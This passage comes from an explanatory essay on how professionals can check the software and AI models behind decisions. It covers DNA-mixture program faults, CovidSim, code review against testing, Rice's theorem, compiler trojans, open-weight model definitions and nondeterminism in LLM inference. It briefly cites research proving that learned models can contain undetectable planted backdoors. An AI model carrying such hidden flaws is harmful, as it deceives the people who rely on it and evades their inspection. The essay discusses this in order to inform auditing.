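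Press reports said the fault had affected 60 Queensland cases. Buckleton and colleagues say the ratio changed slightly in 23 of them, for which the lab issued new statements, and stayed the same in the other 37. STRmix (2021) gives the number of amended statements as 24. It says some of these gave the same ratio as before, because Australian labs report any ratio above 100 billion as 100 billion. It also says the lab corrected every statement before the case reached court. A check of more than 20,000 cases in South Australia and New Zealand found the fault in 22.

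STRmix maintains that none of its faults has affected a conviction. This may be true, but in a notice about a later correction, STRmix described the changes in its trial samples as "all small", although the largest took a likelihood ratio from 114 to 0.2. On the New York lab's scale, that is a change from strong evidence that somebody contributed to weak evidence that he did not.

Courts have sometimes credited code review with finding these faults. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division ordered the release of another program's code and said that analysts had discovered errors after STRmix was forced to reveal its code in 2015. This is wrong for at least the Queensland fault, which the lab's own analysts had noticed in 2014. By early 2021, outside experts had inspected the STRmix code three times under confidentiality agreements. According to STRmix,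 they found no fault that affected its results, although the program contained some at the time.

### CovidSim

People can also review code without a court order, as they did with CovidSim. Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London built this model to simulate how an infection spreads through a population. In March 2020 the group used it to estimate that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die of Covid-19 if nobody acted to stop it, and the estimate helped persuade the government to impose a lockdown. Outsiders could not check the program at the time. Ferguson described it as thousands of lines of undocumented code that he had written more than 13 years earlier to model influenza.

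In late April the group published a version that programmers from Microsoft and GitHub had helped tidy. Software engineers criticised its tangled structure and shortage of automated tests, and some argued that governments should ignore any result based on it. They also objected that the original version remained unpublished.

The most serious complaint was that CovidSim could give different results from identical starting conditions. The model uses random numbers to decide who infects whom, so its results should vary from run to run, but two runs with the same seed should match. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh ran the program and found that such runs did not always match if it loaded a saved population instead of building a new one. The developers replied that the model was meant to be run many times and the results averaged, which would make such differences matter less.

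Stephen Eglen, a computational scientist at Cambridge, then ran the published code with the settings for the March report and got figures mostly within 5% of the originals. This countered the suspicion that the report's numbers were an accident of bad programming, but it could not show that the forecasts were right, because a program can also reproduce a mistaken forecast.

A team led by Peter Coveney at University College London varied the model's inputs and identified the 19 of its 940 parameters that most affected the results. The model could magnify uncertainty about these 19 by up to 300% in its forecasts. The assumed values, such as how well people would keep their distance from one another, were therefore a greater reason for caution about the model than the untidy code.

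### Does code review find faults or only explain them?

Buckleton and colleagues argue that the history of STRmix is typical. They say that every fault they have been involved with in DNA-mixture software came to light through use, testing or repeated calculation. A programmer found the cause in a small section of code only after somebody had investigated an odd result. Of the 14 STRmix faults known when they wrote, people noticed three in ordinary use and found eleven by calculating intermediate results a second way.

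Buckleton and colleagues' most persuasive example involves EuroForMix, a program whose code anyone can read. They compared it with STRmix on a four-person mixture. For one person who had definitely contributed, STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of about 60 billion billion, while EuroForMix gave about 0.02, wrongly suggesting that the person had not contributed. They narrowed the problem down to particular loci and told the developer, who found the mistake and corrected it. Even when the developer directed them to the right section of code, they struggled to see what was wrong. Correcting the mistake changed the ratio more than a thousandfold for 9 of 52 true contributors in a set of test mixtures.

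Nobody found that fault by reading the published code. Reading also did not reveal the error in Lab Retriever, another open program, which treated any probability below 5% that an allele had gone undetected as exactly 5%. Buckleton and colleagues found this error when they tested the simplest possible case, a clean sample from one person. They give similar examples from other fields. In 2017, for example, a radiologist noticed that a medical imaging system was dropping the "<" sign when it passed on reports, so a narrowing of less than 50% in an artery appeared as 50%.

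This is good evidence that testing finds faults that readers miss, but weaker evidence that reading finds little. Their examples come mainly from software that had been tested far more than outsiders had read it. Buckleton told a New Jersey court in 2024 that the developers of STRmix had run more than nine billion comparisons with people who had not contributed to a mixture, whereas only three outside inspections of the code were on record in 2021. Their count also leaves out mistakes that programmers caught by reading one another's code before release.

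Reading code is also slow. *Declaration of Nathaniel Adams and Jeanna Matthews* (2021) gives about 200 lines an hour as an effective pace. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* reports that TrueAllele, a competing program, has 170,000 lines. Reading them once at that pace would take 850 hours. A short, supervised inspection may therefore find no errors only because the reader ran out of time.

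The Alcotest case seems to count against the broader version of the argument. The buffer overflow appears to have been discovered by reviewing code, since the defendants raised it after experts had examined the code, and the court accepted that it was real. Elson cites an earlier article in which Buckleton and others said they knew of no documented case of anyone discovering a fault this way.

The STRmix faults were mistakes, so recalculating the answer by the intended method could expose them. FST's hidden function, by contrast, worked as its programmers intended, but the lab left it out of its published description of the method. An outsider who didn't know about the function could not recalculate the lab's results correctly, and could easily have blamed a mismatch on some harmless difference in settings. Reading the code is a direct way to check whether a program follows its published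 method.

Reading the code can also show whether a fault was deliberate. Emissions tests revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars were much dirtier on the road than the company claimed. Researchers later examined the software from the cars and found a routine that detected the conditions of an official test and switched on the pollution controls.

Buckleton and two of his co-authors helped to develop STRmix. The claim that outsiders gain little from reading code suits them, because defendants want to read theirs. Much of the evidence is also their own account of their mistakes. However, they have declared no financial interest in the program, they publish its faults, and they say that defendants should unambiguously have a right to code review. Their critics also have interests at stake. Adams works as an expert witness, and two of Matthews's co-authors on the 2019 study of FST worked for organisations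 that defend people accused of crimes.

The practical disagreement is mostly about the conditions of access. STRmix lends defence experts a working copy for a renewable period of 60 days and lets them read the code under supervision. Adams and Matthews want code that they can run, pause line by line and examine with their own software. The FST case supports their position. Matthews and colleagues had to switch off the hidden function and compare the results to find out how much it mattered. They could not have done this with a working copy they were unable to change or with code they were only allowed to read.

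## Why can readable code still hide how a system behaves?

An expert with plenty of time and a copy of the program that she can run may still misjudge what it will do, sometimes because she misses a mistake. *Seeking the Source*, by Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues, gives the example of a four-line program that stores two numbers under the names "k" and "l" and should print their sum. The last line has the comment "Print their sum" but adds k to the digit 1 instead of the letter l. In some typefaces the two characters are very hard to tell apart, and a programmer who has read the comment will probably only glance at the code.

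Published code can contain such mistakes for years. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk. It came from a common programming error in open-source software and went unnoticed for two years, although anyone could read the code. Commercial tools designed to find that type of error missed it because its structure was slightly unusual. Programmers can also hide things on purpose. In annual contests, for example, they write programs that secretly miscount votes but whose code looks innocent to other programmers.

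A better reader could have found all of these in the code. But even someone who understands every line may be unable to predict the output, because it also depends on things outside the code.

### Data, settings and surroundings

A program's output depends on the data, as the QRISK2 fault showed, and on settings such as a sepsis model's alarm threshold, which may not appear in the vendor's code. Most programs also rely on code that somebody else wrote, so a reviewer who receives only the vendor's own code has only part of the program. Kroll and colleagues note that the same line can have a radically different meaning depending on the version of a single borrowed component. In PHP, which many websites use, the meaning of some statements depends on a separate configuration file.

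A program may respond to the time of day, to the files on the computer or to other software running alongside it. According to Bellovin and colleagues, a timing fault that stopped the first launch of the space shuttle Columbia appeared in only one of every 67 startups of the crew's computers. They also cite press reports that a newer Alcotest breath tester, the 9510, is sensitive to the outside temperature. To find out whether it had given a particular driver a false reading, an expert would have to test it at the roadside temperature when the driver was tested.

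If a program uses random numbers, its code also cannot show whether the operator manipulated the result. Suppose an agency publishes the code of a lottery that allocates visas. Anyone can check that the code draws winners at random, but an official could run it repeatedly until a friend won, and the result would still be consistent with the code. Kroll and colleagues recommend that such programs take all their random choices from one recorded seed, which the operator cannot choose alone. Others can then repeat the draw and get the same winners.

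Some models also keep learning while people use them. If a model adjusts itself after every decision, a copy disclosed to a court is out of date once the model makes another decision. An investigator trying to reconstruct an earlier decision would need to know what data the model had processed by then, and in what order.

A good record of each decision solves much of this, but Kroll and colleagues warn that a log is an ordinary file, and someone who controls the computer can rewrite it to show events that never happened.

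### Why no tool can check every program

Even a reviewer who had all of this could not build an automated tool that correctly reports, for every program, whether it ever does some particular thing, such as raise an alarm. The mathematician H. G. Rice published a proof of this limit in 1953. His theorem covers any property of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it.

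The proof builds on Alan Turing's earlier result that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then use H to write another program, D. When D receives the text of a program, it uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If H's answer is "stops", D runs for ever, and if the answer is "runs for ever", D stops. When D receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D.

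Now suppose a company sells a checker, C, that can always tell whether a program would raise an alarm for at least one patient. Take any program P and any input x, and write a new program Q that does two things with every patient's record:

1. It runs P on x and ignores the result.
2. It raises an alarm.

If P stops on x, Q raises an alarm for every patient. If P never stops, Q never reaches the second step and raises no alarms at all. Running C on Q would therefore reveal whether P stops on x. Since no program can always work that out, C cannot exist. The same argument works for other properties if the second step is replaced by a program that has the property in question. (If a program that never finishes would itself count as having the property, the argument uses the opposite property.)

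The theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for all programs. Someone may still prove that one particular program is correct, including a program that already exists. A checker can also be useful if it handles many programs correctly and returns "unknown" for the rest. Kroll and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from results like this one than the theorem supports. They write that any analysis of an existing program is bound to be incomplete, and that observers can never be certain a system has a desired property unless its makers designed it to guarantee that property.

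Kroll and colleagues describe several successes of this kind. Researchers have proved mathematically that the core of an operating system, seL4, matches its specification, and Airbus uses similar methods for flight software. Some programming languages make the mistake behind the Heartbleed security flaw impossible. Such work is expensive, but it can be worth the cost when an error could kill someone. The Therac-25, a radiation machine, was put into use based on its manufacturer's claims, and a subtle software bug contributed to six accidents and three deaths.

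Rice's theorem also matters less for a risk score than it might seem to, because a formula with a fixed list of inputs always stops, so a tester could in principle try every possible patient. The difficulty is the number of patients. Fifty yes-or-no inputs have about a quadrillion combinations, and a computer testing a million a second would need roughly 36 years to try them all.

A proof of correctness also depends on the specification, the description of what the program should do. If the specification is wrong, as it was for the model that ranked patients by their future costs, the proof will not reveal the error. Bellovin and colleagues cite a study in which 22 of 50 real security flaws came from mistakes in the requirements or specification. Testers who check a program against its specification will miss such mistakes too.

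### Is this the code that runs?

Computers do not run source code directly. A program called a compiler usually translates it into machine instructions, which people can read only with special tools and much effort. A reviewer who reads the source code is therefore trusting that the program in use came from it.

When the software in use differs from the code that was inspected, the reason is often just that it is an old or unapproved version. Draeger said it had fixed the faults that experts found in the Alcotest 7110, but Bellovin and colleagues cite a 2019 *New York Times* report that the state had not updated its machines. Many American jurisdictions require officials to use certified voting software, but Kroll and colleagues report that in many cases an updated version has gone into use without certification because of pressure to add features or fix bugs. Reading the official program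 could not have exposed another case they mention, in which an employee of an American lottery association installed his own software on the computer that drew the numbers and used what he learned from it to buy winning tickets.

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that recognises the program that checks users' passwords and adds a secret password while translating it. The password program's source code would look clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source code would see the trick. Thompson therefore added a second step, which relies on the fact that people often use an existing compiler to translate the source code of the next version. His compiler would recognise its own source code and insert both tricks into the new copy. The attacker could then delete both tricks from the compiler's source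 code, and each new version would still contain them.

The usual remedy is a reproducible build, in which the same source code, built with the same tools and settings, always produces the same file, bit for bit. Several people can then build the program separately and compare their files with the one the vendor distributes. If the vendor has added anything to its copy, the files will differ.

Reproducible builds are only a partial remedy. If everyone uses the same corrupted compiler, they will all get the same corrupted file. David A. Wheeler developed a way to detect this by rebuilding the suspect compiler with an unrelated one, but somebody still has to trust that the second compiler doesn't contain the same trick. A reproducible build also shows only that a file came from particular source code. Someone must still check that the hospital or police station is running that file, with the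 approved settings and data.

### Can proofs replace disclosure?

Because of problems like these, Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing source code is often not enough to make automated decisions accountable, contrary to the common view. They add that disclosure is often unnecessary, because an organisation can prove certain things about a program while keeping it secret. Secrecy can also be useful, for example to keep tax cheats from learning what triggers an audit.

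Their main goal is what they call procedural regularity. An organisation should be able to show that it applied the same rule to everyone and fixed the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect. They propose two cryptographic tools to achieve this.

The first is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. A bank, for example, could run its lending program through a mathematical procedure that produces a short string of characters and a key. The bank publishes the string, which reveals nothing about the program. If a court later orders the bank to disclose the program, the bank hands it over with the key, and anyone can check that they match the string. In practice the bank could not find a different program that also matched, so it could not replace a discriminatory rule with a fair one after a complaint without detection.

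The second tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. The bank would publish separate commitments to its program, an applicant's data and the decision. It would then prove that running that program on that data gives that decision, without disclosing any of the three. Sometimes the bank could also prove other facts about the program, such as that the applicant's score would have been the same if her recorded gender had been different.

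Hicks (2022) objects in *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law* that these proofs offer little to someone who thinks the system itself is wrong. A judge who checks one gets only a yes or no from the computer. The proof cannot show that the inputs were true, and a program with faulty logic will pass as long as it runs as written.

Hicks's main example is Horizon, the accounting system the British Post Office used in its branches. The subpostmasters who ran the branches had to cover any shortfall that Horizon showed, and some faced criminal prosecution. The courts presumed that computer evidence was reliable unless someone produced evidence to the contrary. The Post Office had access to a log of known errors but did not disclose its contents. The subpostmasters could not force enough disclosure to establish that Horizon was unreliable until they sued as a group.

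A proof that Horizon had run correctly might not have helped the subpostmasters. Hicks imagines a case where the accounting part works but the screen shows a wrong figure. A subpostmaster who tries to correct that figure by hand creates a real discrepancy in the accounts, yet the accounting part could still be proved correct. Proving the whole system correct would probably have been impractical, since large systems combine many programs, machines and networks that change constantly. Hicks would prefer operators to keep tamper-evident logs that the people affected can examine.

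Kroll and colleagues concede that procedural regularity does not make a rule a good one, and they expect courts to open the sealed envelopes when there is a dispute. Their argument that disclosure is unnecessary is convincing when the question is whether a bank applied the same rule to two applicants, but much weaker when the question is whether the rule contains a mistake. An organisation can only prove properties that somebody has thought to state, so its proofs can miss a fault that nobody has anticipated.

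Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that access to code helps with unknown faults, because it shows a tester where to look. A tester with the code can run every test an outsider could, and can also see where the program's behaviour changes. If the code treats patients aged 65 and over differently, she will test ages 64 and 65. If it treats everyone aged 40 to 64 the same way, one test may be enough for that whole group.

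Some faults are almost impossible to find without the code. Bellovin and colleagues describe an encrypted version of Telnet, an old system for logging in to distant computers. A bug made it use the same key most of the time, so anyone who knew the key could read the traffic. A simple test would have found nothing wrong because the encrypted messages still looked random. In another case, somebody added a secret password to a firewall made by Juniper. A tester would have had no realistic chance of guessing the password, and even someone reading the code could easily have missed it because it looked like text that programmers use for debugging.

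*Seeking the Source* points to certified voting machines, in which outside reviewers have repeatedly found serious flaws. In 2007 California gave independent teams the source code of the systems it planned to use the following year, and their findings cast significant doubt on every one. Matt Blaze, a co-author of the paper, led one of those reviews, so he has a stake in the method. Even so, a proof that the machines followed their own code seems unlikely to have revealed the same flaws.

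### When the behaviour is in the weights

A reviewer can read a learned model's code correctly, confirm that it is the code in use and still know very little about the model's decisions, because those depend on the weights, which the program typically loads from a separate file. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) notes that the designers usually choose only the inputs and the possible answers.

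An invented sepsis score with two inputs shows what can go wrong. One input is whether the patient has a fast pulse. The other is whether she has a high level of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when the body is under severe strain. Each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The program first calculates

z = −4 + 1 × (fast pulse) + 3 × (high lactate)

and then turns z into a score between 0 and 1:

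score = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here exp(−z) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −z. The program raises an alarm if the score is above 0.2. For a patient with high lactate and a normal pulse, z is −4 + 3 = −1, so the score is 1 / (1 + 2.718), or about 0.27. This is above 0.2, so the alarm sounds.

Suppose someone preparing the weight file types 0.3 instead of 3. For the same patient, z is −3.7 and the score is 0.02, so there is no alarm. The table gives the scores for every possible patient.

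| Patient | Score with a lactate weight of 3 | Score with a lactate weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pulse, normal lactate | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Fast pulse only | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| High lactate only | 0.27 (alarm) | 0.02 |
| Both | 0.50 (alarm) | 0.06 |

With the wrong file, the program never raises an alarm. It doesn't crash or show an error message, and each score looks like a healthy patient's. Testing it on patients with normal lactate would not reveal the mistake, because their scores are the same with either file.

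A programmer reviewing the code would approve it in both cases, because it correctly loads the weights, multiplies, adds and compares the result with the threshold. A reproducible build would also match. If the hospital had committed to the wrong file from the start, it could even prove that it had applied the same faulty formula to every patient. Comparing the file with an earlier copy would reveal the error only if the earlier copy was correct.

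A doctor who could not read code might do better than the programmer, because she knows something about patients that the programmer may not, and this file is short enough for her to use that knowledge. If she saw the three numbers −4, 1 and 0.3, she might well ask why high lactate counts for less than a fast pulse. She would be unlikely to notice a weight of 2.5 in place of 3, however. In a model with many overlapping inputs, a weight can also look odd and still be right, because the effect that related inputs have in common is split across their weights.

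A model with millions of weights has no single number for lactate to inspect. Ramotti's *A Transparent Decision-Making in the Digital Age* argues that, because of such opacity, a right to see source code is not enough to make public decisions transparent.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under cryptographic assumptions, a learned model can contain planted flaws that no efficient inspection will find.

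## What does publishing a large model's weights let a professional check?

A person who has a copy of a large model's weights can run the model on any case she chooses, even if nobody can find a flaw by inspecting the weights. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight models, so anyone can download their weights. Other companies keep the weights and let customers send questions to a model on the company's computers. In 2025, this hosted access was the most common form of release among the models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026).

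### Open-weight and open-source models

Open-source software comes with its source code and permission to use, study, change and share it. An open-weight model may come without its training code or training data, and people disagree about how much more a developer must publish before calling the model open source.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* in October 2024. The definition requires a developer to release the weights, the code that prepared the data and trained the model, and any training data it may freely share. The developer need only say where to get data that are public or on sale, but it must describe in detail any data it cannot share, such as patient records. The information about the data must allow a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system",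 as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0*. When volunteers tried the definition on existing models, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed.

The rule on training data has drawn the most criticism. Bradley Kühn, a veteran free software campaigner, objects that the definition does not ensure the public can reproduce how a model was built. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, Kühn (2024) blames this on OSI's wish for a definition that existing systems could already meet. He would have issued recommendations instead of a definition, and admits he does not yet know whether fully public training data should be compulsory.

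OSI replies that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, because privacy and copyright law often let developers train on data they may not share. It suggests that a hospital could use the description of the withheld data to assemble a similar dataset from its own patients. That might work for a small model, but Comet, the medical model described earlier, learned from 118 million patient records, and no single hospital could assemble a similar dataset. A doctor could still learn from a description which patients the training data left out, but she would have to trust the developer's account.

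*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) sorts models into three classes by how many of 17 components the developer releases.

| Class | What the developer releases | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | The network's design, final weights, technical report, test results, model card and a similar card for the data | Run and change the model, but not confirm everything the developer claims about it |
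| II, Open Tooling | All of the above, plus the code for training, running and testing, and the test data | Repeat the developer's tests |
| I, Open Science | All of the above, plus the training data, the code that prepared them, a research paper and copies of the weights saved during training | Follow the model's development from start to finish |

A medical model whose developer withholds patient records could therefore satisfy OSI's definition but could not reach Class I. A Class III model fails OSI's definition if its developer doesn't release the training code. The framework also requires open licences for nearly every component, so a model whose licence forbids certain uses doesn't qualify for any class.

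In May 2026 the G7 digital ministers (2026) endorsed non-binding labels for AI. "Weights Available AI" comes with weights and the code to run them, under a licence that restricts their use. "Open Weights AI" has no such restrictions. "Open Source AI" adds the training code and the training data, except data that the developer cannot share for legal or technical reasons. "Open Source AI with Open Data" requires all the training data, without exception. The Open Source Initiative (2026), which helped to draft the labels, notes that they permit fewer gaps in the data than its own definition does.

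A buyer cannot rely on developers to use such labels correctly. The company Proton describes its assistant Lumo as open source, but the European Open Source AI Index found nothing open about it.

The European Open Source AI Index, based at Radboud University in the Netherlands, rates models on 14 criteria, including data, weights, training code, documentation and licences. On 27 August 2026 it listed 123 systems, with YuLan-Mini, Apertus, BLOOMZ and OLMo at the top and Lumo at the bottom. Among the best-known models, gpt-oss ranked 61st, DeepSeek R1 66th, Llama 4 86th and Qwen 118th.

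The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. In 2025, 13 companies averaged 41 points, down from an average of 58 the year before (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Some of the fall may come from harder questions, since 55 of the 100 were new and only nine were unchanged. The five developers of open-weight models scored higher on average than the other eight companies, but two of the five, DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored only 32 and 26 (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The 13 companies averaged 15% on the size, contents and availability of their training data.

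The two indexes can disagree sharply. IBM received the Transparency Index's highest score ever, 95, for its Granite 3.3 model, but a later version of Granite ranked 71st on the European list. The Transparency Index also counts facts about a company's policies and customers, which the European index does not consider. A hospital choosing a model would learn more from the answers to the few questions that matter to it than from either ranking.

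Complete releases exist but are rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that OSI asks for. By contrast, a Swiss public consortium published the weights, data and training code for its model Apertus. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored the documentation of 39 models on questions based on the EU's AI Act. Apertus 70B scored 38 out of 42, against an average of 26.9.

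### What a copy of the weights allows

Suppose a hospital downloads a model with 70 billion weights to read referral letters and list each patient's drug allergies. At the usual two bytes per weight, the file is about 140 gigabytes, so the hospital needs a specialised machine to run it.

The hospital can first keep the model at one version and check that it hasn't changed. A standard program calculates a short fingerprint from the file, and the fingerprint would almost certainly change if even one weight did. Staff save the fingerprint with every answer, along with the version and settings of the software that runs the model. The developer cannot alter the hospital's copy or take it back. White and colleagues list this inability to recall a model as both a benefit and a risk of open models, because it also applies to dangerous ones.

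Staff who have a copy of the weights can rerun a past case. If the model missed a penicillin allergy in March and the patient complains in November, staff can load the same weights and give the model the same letter and instructions. They can also change one thing at a time, for example by moving the allergy from the last page to the first or by spelling out an abbreviation. If the model now finds the allergy, they can look for other letters with the same problem. This works only if somebody saved the original letter and instructions.

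A local copy also lets the hospital test the model on thousands of its own confidential letters without sending them to anyone. This is probably the most valuable use of the weights, since researchers found the flaws in the first Epic sepsis model by comparing its scores with their own patients' outcomes. The hospital could also test a closed model this way if the vendor promises by contract to delete the letters after processing them, and Mozilla counts ready-made privacy and security arrangements among the advantages that closed models still have. If the hospital compresses the weights to fit a cheaper machine, it should test the compressed version, which may give different answers.

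The weights also show how close the model came to giving another answer. A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it calculates a score z for each token it could write next, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here p(i) is the probability of token i, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. At a low temperature, the model nearly always writes the token with the highest score.

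Suppose staff ask the model whether a letter mentions an allergy, the temperature is 1, and only two tokens have scores high enough to affect the result. If "no" scores 2 and "yes" scores 1, the probability of "no" is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. If "no" scores 6 and "yes" still scores 1, it is over 99%. The doctor would most likely read "no" in both cases, but the hospital could have a person check every letter where the probability was below, say, 95%.

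Staff would first have to check whether the probabilities are reliable. Among letters where the model gives its answer a probability of about 73%, about 73% of the answers should be right. Long answers are harder to check this way, because the probability may only be split between two ways of phrasing the same thing. Some hosted services return probabilities for only a few tokens or none.

Researchers with the weights can also record the numbers a model computes between the question and the answer, and alter them to see what changes, but those numbers are hard to interpret.

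Finally, the owner of a copy can adapt it by training it further. Saul, a model for legal text from the company Equall, is an adaptation of Mixtral. A law firm could do the same with its own contracts. The result is a new model, so the original developer's test results no longer apply. It also retains what the original learned, so even if Equall published every legal document it used, a lawyer would still not know what Mixtral was trained on.

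### What the weights leave out

Nobody can recover a full list of the training documents from the weights. Without that list, published test scores are hard to interpret, since a model may do well on questions it saw during training. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published results on their models' abilities, but none adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data.

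When the French company Mistral released a large model's weights without its data, Andreas Liesenfeld, a co-founder of the European index, went further and wrote that true performance evaluation and compliance testing were impossible without documented data (Liesenfeld, 2025). This is too strong for a hospital that tests a model on its own letters. Those letters have never been public, so the model is unlikely to have seen them, and the hospital can measure the model's error rate without knowing its training data. Liesenfeld's complaint is fair for scores on public tests and for legal questions, such as whether the developer had the right to use the data.

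A professional cannot tell from the weights why the developer made particular choices. If a model avoids questions about drug doses, for example, the weights do not show whether the developer intended this or whether it is a side effect of other training. The Open Source Initiative points out that, without the training code and copies of the weights saved during training, auditors also struggle to establish when and where a bias entered the model.

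The weights are also not a readable account of what the model does. A person reading one weight per second without a break would need roughly 2,200 years to read all the weights of a 70-billion-weight model. She would probably understand little more about the model at the end, because no single weight stands for a concept such as penicillin.

Many professionals use a product that a vendor has built around an open-weight model. The vendor may have trained the model further, given it hidden instructions, connected it to a database or filtered its answers. A lawyer who downloads and tests the public weights may therefore be testing something quite different from the product she uses. She needs the vendor to disclose these changes, or she has to test the product itself.

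### Repeating an answer from a hosted model

A professional who uses a hosted model may be unable to repeat an answer because the model has changed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), asked the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 whether various numbers were prime. The March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%. A doctor who had tested the March version could not have assumed her results held for the June version.

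Many providers let customers choose a dated version that stays the same, but they eventually retire it, and a dispute over a professional decision can easily continue after that. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it immediately removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users after they complained. Wan and colleagues found that all 13 companies published a log of changes to their models, so users can at least see that a version has changed.

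The other obstacle is that the same version often gives different answers to the same question, even at a temperature of zero, where the program always picks the token with the highest score and so should repeat its answer. Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab studied the reason in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

The problem starts with rounding, which can make a computer's total depend on the order in which it adds the numbers. A computer that keeps only three digits of any number would add 0.4 to 100, get 100.4 and round this to 100. Adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. But if it first added the two 0.4s to make 0.8, and then added 100, it would get 100.8 and round this to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but their totals can still differ slightly for the same reason.

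He found that the differences arise mainly because a provider's server handles questions from several customers together, in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the program adds numbers. A different order can change the rounding slightly. If two tokens have almost equal scores, that can change which one ranks first, and the choice of token affects everything the model writes afterwards. A lawyer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Many engineers had blamed processors that work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, but the usual programs give the same result every time if they receive exactly the same work.

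To measure the effect, He's team asked an open-weight Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The team then rewrote the relevant parts of the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. After this change, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. In a test on a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds and the best version of the new software took 42.

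The eight odd answers about Feynman were harmless, but such differences can affect whether an answer is right. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Jiayi Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that a small reasoning model's accuracy at a temperature of zero varied by up to 9 percentage points when they changed the number and type of processors and the batch size. As a remedy, they kept storing the weights in a compact form but did the calculations with more digits.

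A hospital with its own copy of the weights can apply either remedy, and can keep the same kind of processor for cases it may have to repeat. A customer of a hosted service depends on the provider to do this. Repeating an answer exactly helps establish what happened in a disputed case, but does not show whether the answer is correct. Variation can help with that, because when a model gives different answers to the same question, the case is a close one for the model.

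### What openness costs in accuracy

In 2025 an open-weight model could match or beat proprietary ones on medical tasks. In *Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses* (2025), Thomas Buckley and colleagues tested the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B and the proprietary GPT-4 on 70 difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Llama's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 70% of cases, compared with 64% for GPT-4. Llama had some advantage because GPT-4 was more than a year older.

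*MedHELM* (Bedi and colleagues, 2025) was broader, comparing nine models on 35 sets of medical tasks, including writing notes and answering patients. The open-weight DeepSeek R1 won 66% of its head-to-head comparisons with the other models, and OpenAI's o3-mini, the best of the proprietary models, won 64%.

Leads of this size can disappear quickly. On HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations marked against criteria written by doctors, OpenAI reported 30% for its open-weight gpt-oss-120b and 32% for its proprietary o3. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 and two days later launched GPT-5, which scored 46%.

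More recent figures cover professional work in general. Mozilla reported in September 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones, and that the best open model was only three points below the leader on a general index of ability. The gap was wider on GDPval-AA, a test of tasks from many occupations, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead of K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. By the standard Elo formula, judges would prefer Fable 5's work in about 63% of direct comparisons. The score combines all the occupations, so the gap for doctors or lawyers could be larger or smaller.

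Lawyers with long case files have particular reason to be cautious, because the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41% on a test of finding several facts hidden in a million-token text, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%.

An organisation that wants to run the model itself may lose more accuracy because its hardware is limited than because it chose an open model. The best models that fit on a single server were ten points below the leader on the general index, and the best that fit on one graphics processor were 23 points below. A hospital that chose an open model to keep its letters on its own machines should therefore compare the hosted alternative with the version it can afford to run, which may be much weaker than the most publicised open model.

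## Can anyone read how a large model reached its answer?

A hospital with its own copy of a model can discover that moving an allergy from the last page of a letter to the first changes the answer, but it still won't know how the model used the letter to reach that answer. The companies that train the largest models have much the same problem. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that when such a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows at a precise level why it chooses certain words or why it occasionally makes a mistake.

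Researchers have tried to find out how a model reached its answer by scoring how much each part of the input influenced it, studying the numbers the network computes along the way, and reading the reasoning the model writes out. Any of these methods can produce something to show a doctor, but she needs to know whether it accurately describes how the model reached the answer in front of her.

### Scores for the influence of each input

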